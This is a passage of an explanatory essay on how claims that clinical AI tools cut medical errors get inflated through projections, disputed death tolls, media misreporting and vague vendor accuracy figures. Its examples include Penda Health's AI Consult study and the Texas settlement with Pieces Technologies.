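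Even the lower projection assumes that the effect lasts all year and that managers keep coaching clinicians. In the first month, before the coaching began, diagnostic errors fell by 6.4%, a change that could have been due to chance. That reduction would prevent about 5,300 errors a year.

Readers may also take 22,000 averted errors to mean 22,000 patients spared harm. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues had a best estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Over the same 238,400 eligible visits, that would be about 1,200 fewer failures a year, with a range from 3,100 fewer to 240 more. That range is closer to what a patient would want to know than the number of averted errors.

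### A disputed death toll

National death tolls are an even worse multiplier, and papers on safety software often open with one. *Summary and Frequency of Barriers to Adoption of CPOE in the U.S* begins with the Institute of Medicine's 1999 estimate that medical errors kill 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year, then introduces computerised ordering as a potential solution. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the software would prevent those deaths, though the paper doesn't claim this.

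A more recent and much larger figure is 250,000 deaths a year, which would make medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States. Martin Makary and Michael Daniel of Johns Hopkins University published it in the BMJ in 2016. They took four earlier estimates of how often a hospital admission ends in a preventable death caused by care, averaged them and multiplied by the number of admissions:

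0.71% × 35.4 million ≈ 251,000

The four estimates ranged from 0.38% to 1.13%, or from 135,000 to 400,000 deaths. Three of them were based on a combined 35 deaths.

Kaveh Shojania and Mary Dixon-Woods, who study patient safety, objected in 2017 that the underlying studies were not designed to count deaths from error. About 715,000 people died in American hospitals each year, so the estimate would mean that error caused more than a third of those deaths. Studies in which doctors review individual deaths find far fewer caused by error. Rodwin and colleagues pooled eight of these studies in 2020 and estimated that 3.1% of hospital deaths were preventable, or about 22,000 American deaths a year.

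Much of this gap comes from differences in which deaths researchers attribute to error. If a patient close to death from cancer has a bad reaction to a drug and dies a day later, one researcher may attribute the death to error and another to cancer. Makary and Daniel rightly point out that death certificates don't record errors, so nobody can count these deaths directly. That is a reason to give a range, and the lower estimates deserve at least as much weight as the higher ones, because they come from judgements about whether better care would have saved the patient.

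A company could apply AI Consult's 16% reduction in diagnostic errors to the larger estimate of about 250,000 deaths a year and advertise 40,000 American lives saved annually. Using the estimate of 22,000 deaths, it would get about 3,500. Neither number would be evidence that the tool saves lives, because the 16% came from ratings of notes in Kenyan primary care clinics and the deaths happened in American hospitals.

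### From the paper to the headline

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company's announcement of the AI Consult study, gives more detail than much of the coverage that followed. It leads with the reductions in errors and repeats the projection of 22,000 diagnostic errors. It also discloses that OpenAI paid for the study, and reports that patients' outcomes did not differ significantly and that a randomised trial had begun. It leaves out the confidence intervals, the low agreement between the physicians who rated the visits, and the longer visits.

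| Account | Fewer errors | No significant difference in patient outcomes | Longer visits | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's announcement | Reported | Reported | Left out | Links to the paper |
| TIME | Reported | Left out | Left out | Not yet in a journal |
| Citizen Digital, Kenya | Reported | Left out | Quotes a claim of no extra workload | Wrongly places it in Nature Medicine |

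Park (2025), in TIME's *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, correctly reported that the researchers were still submitting the paper to a journal. Muriuki (2025), in Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*, wrongly reported that Nature Medicine had published it. This mistake matters because readers reasonably assume that independent experts have checked a paper in a leading journal. Nature Medicine did publish a study of AI Consult the following year, but it was the trial that found no significant difference in treatment failure.

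Muriuki also quotes the chief executive of Easy Clinic, the company that supplies Penda's record system, claiming "75% clinician adoption" without additional workload. The paper reports no such adoption rate. The 75% seems to come from a survey, in which three-quarters of the 36 clinicians who had the tool and replied said it had improved their care substantially. As for workload, the median visit in that study took 3.4 minutes longer with the tool. (In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the claim may turn out to be nearly right for routine use.)

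Small errors also show how little people check results when they copy them. OpenAI reports 20,859 visits in the group with the tool, while the paper's table gives 20,589. The larger figure plus the 18,990 visits in the other group equals the 39,849 in the paper's abstract, so somebody probably swapped two digits. *Kenya's AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters* (Shroff, 2025), a digest for doctors, lists 16 clinics instead of 15. These errors don't affect the conclusions.

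Reporting on the 2026 trial was more careful about patients but still confusing. Michigan Public ran a story describing a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham gave the failure rates as 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Both are accurate, because only the 23% figure is adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. But readers would think from the first account that failures had fallen and from the second that they had risen. A sentence explaining the adjustment would have prevented this.

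### An error rate below 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying patients' data to the software. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement*, 2024). His office alleged that the company's accuracy figures, including the hallucination rate, were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived those hospitals.

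Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the agreement imposes no financial penalty, but it requires the company to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance and to tell customers how to use the products and how they could lead to harm. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that the agreement lasts five years, but Paxton's office can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

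Pieces also accused Paxton of overstating his case. The company maintains that the agreement concerns only how it reported hallucination rates, doesn't mention the safety of its products, and contains no evidence of danger to the public. Neither Paxton's press release nor the company's rebuttal gives the number of summaries checked or severe hallucinations found, so an outsider can't tell who is right. No court ruled on the case, and it did not establish the true error rate.

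The advertised rate of just under 1 in 100,000 is also hard to interpret without a unit. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain about 54 severe hallucinations. If it was per factual statement, and each summary contained about 57 statements, like those in the Mount Sinai study of Epic's assistant, they would contain about 3,100.

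Pieces pointed out that the industry has no standard system for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries, and that the company had spent years developing its own. The lack of a standard was a good reason to publish its definition of "severe" and its raw counts alongside the rate. Without them, hospitals could not check the rate or compare it with a competitor's.

### What the law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, expects a company to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" before making a health claim. Under its 2022 guidance, this generally means randomised controlled trials in people. A test on stored cases could support an advertisement about how many errors a tool flagged, but probably not a claim that the tool makes patients safer.

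The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. A company can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and may not have to show that patients do better. A 2016 law also exempts some decision support software if it meets certain conditions, including that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A hospital therefore can't treat clearance or exemption as proof that a tool reduces errors.

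The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device performs as its maker intends and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It also bans claims that mislead users about a device's performance or safety. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an assessment by an independent body before it goes on sale. The evidence required depends on a product's stated purpose, so a company that claims only to "support clinicians" has less to prove than one that claims to prevent errors.

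American states can also act. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, write that the Texas attorney general interprets the state's deceptive-trade law as covering almost anything a company publishes, whether or not a consumer relied on it. A November 2025 petition against the games company Roblox cites a blog post from 2009. Under that interpretation, a developer's announcement about a pilot could still cause it legal trouble years later.

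### What hospitals and patients lose

The most direct danger is that a hospital removes a human check because it believes the software has made that check unnecessary. In the surgical intensive care unit described earlier, the error rate fell from 14.12% to 5.13% after clinical pharmacists joined the team. The hypothetical prescription checker would have cut it only to about 10.8%, so a manager who replaced the pharmacists with a checker that "reduces errors by 24%" would more than double the error rate.

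Clinicians may also check the model's output less carefully. A doctor who believes that severe mistakes occur once in 100,000 summaries has little reason to compare a summary with the record, so an inflated accuracy claim can make automation bias worse. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could erode clinicians' skills. A hospital that later found its tool didn't work could therefore have trouble returning to working without it.

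Claims of safer care can also influence spending. In 2009, the US Congress set aside up to $29 billion over ten years to encourage healthcare providers to adopt electronic records, with computerised ordering among the requirements. Five years later, Nuckols and colleagues found that no earlier systematic review had examined the net effect of computerised ordering on preventable injuries. Their results suggest that the spending may well have helped patients, but Congress committed the money before anyone had pooled the evidence.

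Staff time can cost more than the software when clinics use language-model tools. AI Consult's model cost 4 cents per patient in the trial. If every eligible visit at Penda took 3.4 minutes longer, as in the 2025 study, clinicians would spend about 13,500 extra hours a year on those visits, time they could otherwise give to other patients. A clinic might gladly accept the longer visits if the tool had a proven benefit.

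Early claims can also make it harder to test whether a tool makes care safer. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told TIME that the 2025 findings had changed what Penda considers standard care, and that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." The trial of patient outcomes had finished enrolling patients by then. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of that trial, estimates in Michigan Public's report that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Its organisers would have to persuade managers at many clinics to withhold a tool they might already believe in. Ethics committees are also reluctant to approve a comparison when doctors feel sure which group will do better.

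### The cost of waiting

Supporters of faster adoption reply that usual care is dangerous too, and that patients suffer while researchers wait for proof. The same argument arose in 2005, when critics of Koppel and colleagues' study worried that hospitals would use it to justify delaying computerised prescribing. The Kenyan research gives the argument some support. Penda's reviewers judged that correct use of AI Consult might have prevented both deaths in the 2025 study, including the one in the comparison group, where the clinician couldn't see the alerts.

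Cases like these deserve serious attention, but they can't show how many patients die because of a delay. The reviewers started with patients who had been harmed and looked back for alerts. A fair count would also include patients who were harmed because a clinician followed a wrong alert, and those who had needless tests or drugs. The argument rests on the assumption that a tool has a net benefit, which is what researchers are trying to establish. At the Australian children's hospital, waiting would have spared some patients a temporary rise in dangerous errors.

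Withholding a tool from a trial's comparison group usually does modest harm. If the Kenyan trial's best estimate is right, withholding AI Consult from its 4,654 comparison patients led to about 23 extra treatment failures. At the end of the confidence interval most favourable to the tool, the number would be about 60. If the tool instead caused one extra failure per 1,000 patients, using it at every eligible visit would cause about 240 a year, and nobody would notice them without a comparison group.

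A staggered rollout in random order can often provide a comparison group without delaying the launch. The 2025 comparison of AI Consult took 11 weeks, during which half of Penda's clinicians were already using the tool.

Clinics shouldn't have to wait for a trial of 100,000 patients before using any new tool. Where a clinical officer has no senior colleague to ask, a cheap tool that has done well in a controlled comparison of errors may be a sensible choice, provided the clinic keeps its existing checks and can switch the tool off. The case for using it is much weaker where it would replace a pharmacist. In either setting, a clinic that adopts the tool can tell staff and patients that nobody yet knows whether it prevents harm.
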